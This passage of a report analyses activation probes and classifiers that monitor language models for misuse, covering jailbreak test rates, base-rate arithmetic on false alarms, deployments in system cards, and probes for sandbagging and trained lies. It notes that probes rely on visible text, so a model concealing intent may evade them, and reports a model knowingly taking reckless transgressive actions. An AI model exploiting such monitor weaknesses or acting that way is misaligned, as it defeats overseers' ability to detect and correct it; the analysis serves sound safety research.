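| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and clear, but the other two improvements are less certain. The paper highlights a fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the researchers' own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems, which had no probe, had lower rates than the final one.

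The evidence on jailbreaks rests on a single event. If the final system were as vulnerable as the cascade without a probe, we would expect 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, with a 48% chance of seeing one or none. Even at the older system's rate, that chance would be about 12%. These calculations treat attempts as independent, which they aren't, and the systems protected different Claude models. The results do suggest that replacing most of the compute-heavy checks with a probe didn't make the defence much worse. Nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions in an estimated 1,736 hours of trying.

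Both companies tested their own products. Anthropic invited outsiders to attack its system, which makes its results more credible than those of an internal test. But Anthropic chose the questions, the payments and the measure of success. Independent researchers can't repeat the main experiments in either paper without access to the activations of closed models.

### Few harmful requests among many harmless ones

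Low false positive rates can still produce mostly false alarms, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 10 of a million requests are harmful, and a monitor detects 90% of them with a false positive rate of 0.1%:

> true alarms = 10 × 0.9 = 9
>
> false alarms = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. For half of them to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.0009%, or one false alarm per 111,000 harmless requests.

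A two-stage cascade can reduce false alarms. Suppose the first stage, a probe, flags 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, and the second stage flags 95% of the harmful and 1% of the harmless requests it receives. Both stages then flag about 9 harmful and 500 harmless requests. This halves the false alarms, and the second stage, which takes more compute, runs on only 5% of traffic. But the 1% must be measured on harmless requests that the probe has already flagged. These are probably harder to classify than average, so a rate measured on ordinary traffic would be too low.

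Anthropic's 0.05% refusal rate means 500 refusals per million requests. If only 10 of those million requests were harmful, at least 490 of the refusals would be mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many of the refused requests were harmful or how many harmful requests the system let through, so its precision and detection rate on real traffic are unknown.

Rates this low are also hard to measure. The Gemini test set had 812 long harmless prompts, and the attention-weighted probe raised no false alarms on them. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.37%, or 3,700 false alarms per million long prompts. Showing that a rate is below 0.0009% would take more than 300,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm.

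### System cards and stated deployments

Developers publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards. These cards and related announcements show where probes are in use, but give less detail than the two papers. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced new probes that measure activations during a response to detect misuse for cyberattacks. Cyber Security News reported that there are six. Fortune (2026) reported that the probes would flag potential misuse in real time. Flagging does not itself stop a response, and Carlini and colleagues wrote only that Anthropic may introduce blocking. Their announcement gives no detection or false positive rates.

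Anthropic gave its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to vetted partners. According to *Section 3*, a third-party summary of the system card's chapter on cybersecurity, probes monitored three categories of use. The first, such as developing computer worms, has virtually no harmless purpose. The second, such as writing exploits, has some legitimate uses but could cause serious harm. The third, such as looking for vulnerabilities, is often harmless. Because the users were trusted defenders, an alarm didn't block anything, so false alarms mattered much less.

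Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a stricter arrangement for the general public. When classifiers detect certain topics in cybersecurity or biology, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's launch post as calling these classifiers "separate AI systems", so they are not evidence about activation probes.

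The classifiers show how a company can choose its false positive rate. Anthropic deliberately set them to trigger on requests that were probably harmless, with a larger safety margin than in any earlier launch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" was passed to a weaker model instead of Fable 5. Anthropic later adjusted the biology classifiers to trigger on far fewer harmless requests. A higher rate of false alarms is easier to defend when flagged requests go to a weaker model, because this affects the user less than a refusal.

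*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), a research paper from OpenAI, studies methods that include describing the monitoring task to the model in a prompt and then applying a probe to the resulting activations. It does not report a deployment. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports deploying a monitor for personal data with the Japanese internet company Rakuten. It also reports that probes on SAE latents beat other methods when trained on synthetic examples and tested on production data. By contrast, Kantamneni's and Smith's groups found that ordinary probes transferred better. Goodfire's result concerns a different task, and the company has a commercial interest in the outcome.

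### From harmful requests to hidden intent

A request for malware is visible in the text, so people can label it. Security experts labelled the short attacks in the Gemini data, and a language model labelled the data for the probe that Cunningham and colleagues analysed. A probe trained on such labels can reproduce their errors, but people can find those errors by reading the exchanges. If a model hides its intentions, its text may contain no evidence of them.

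*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested how much probes for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), sycophancy and bias depend on text that reveals the behaviour. When the researchers filtered out such text, including system prompts and written reasoning, the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points on a scale of 100. Good results on harmful requests may partly depend on similar visible evidence, so they are a poor guide to how well probes detect what a model conceals.

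Anthropic has also begun to use activations for the harder problem. In its assessment of Mythos 5, it monitored them for signs that the model recognised misbehaviour or a test without mentioning it. Anthropic concludes from its analyses of the model's internals that Mythos 5 is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive while it carries them out. The monitoring was part of an investigation in which researchers can follow up each finding, not an alarm on user traffic.

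Real cases would be as rare for an automatic lie alarm as for a misuse alarm, and the detector would be much weaker. Apollo's probe has an estimated 5% detection rate and 1% false positive rate. If 10 in a million responses were trained lies, the probe would catch one lie and raise about 20,000 false alarms in every two million responses.
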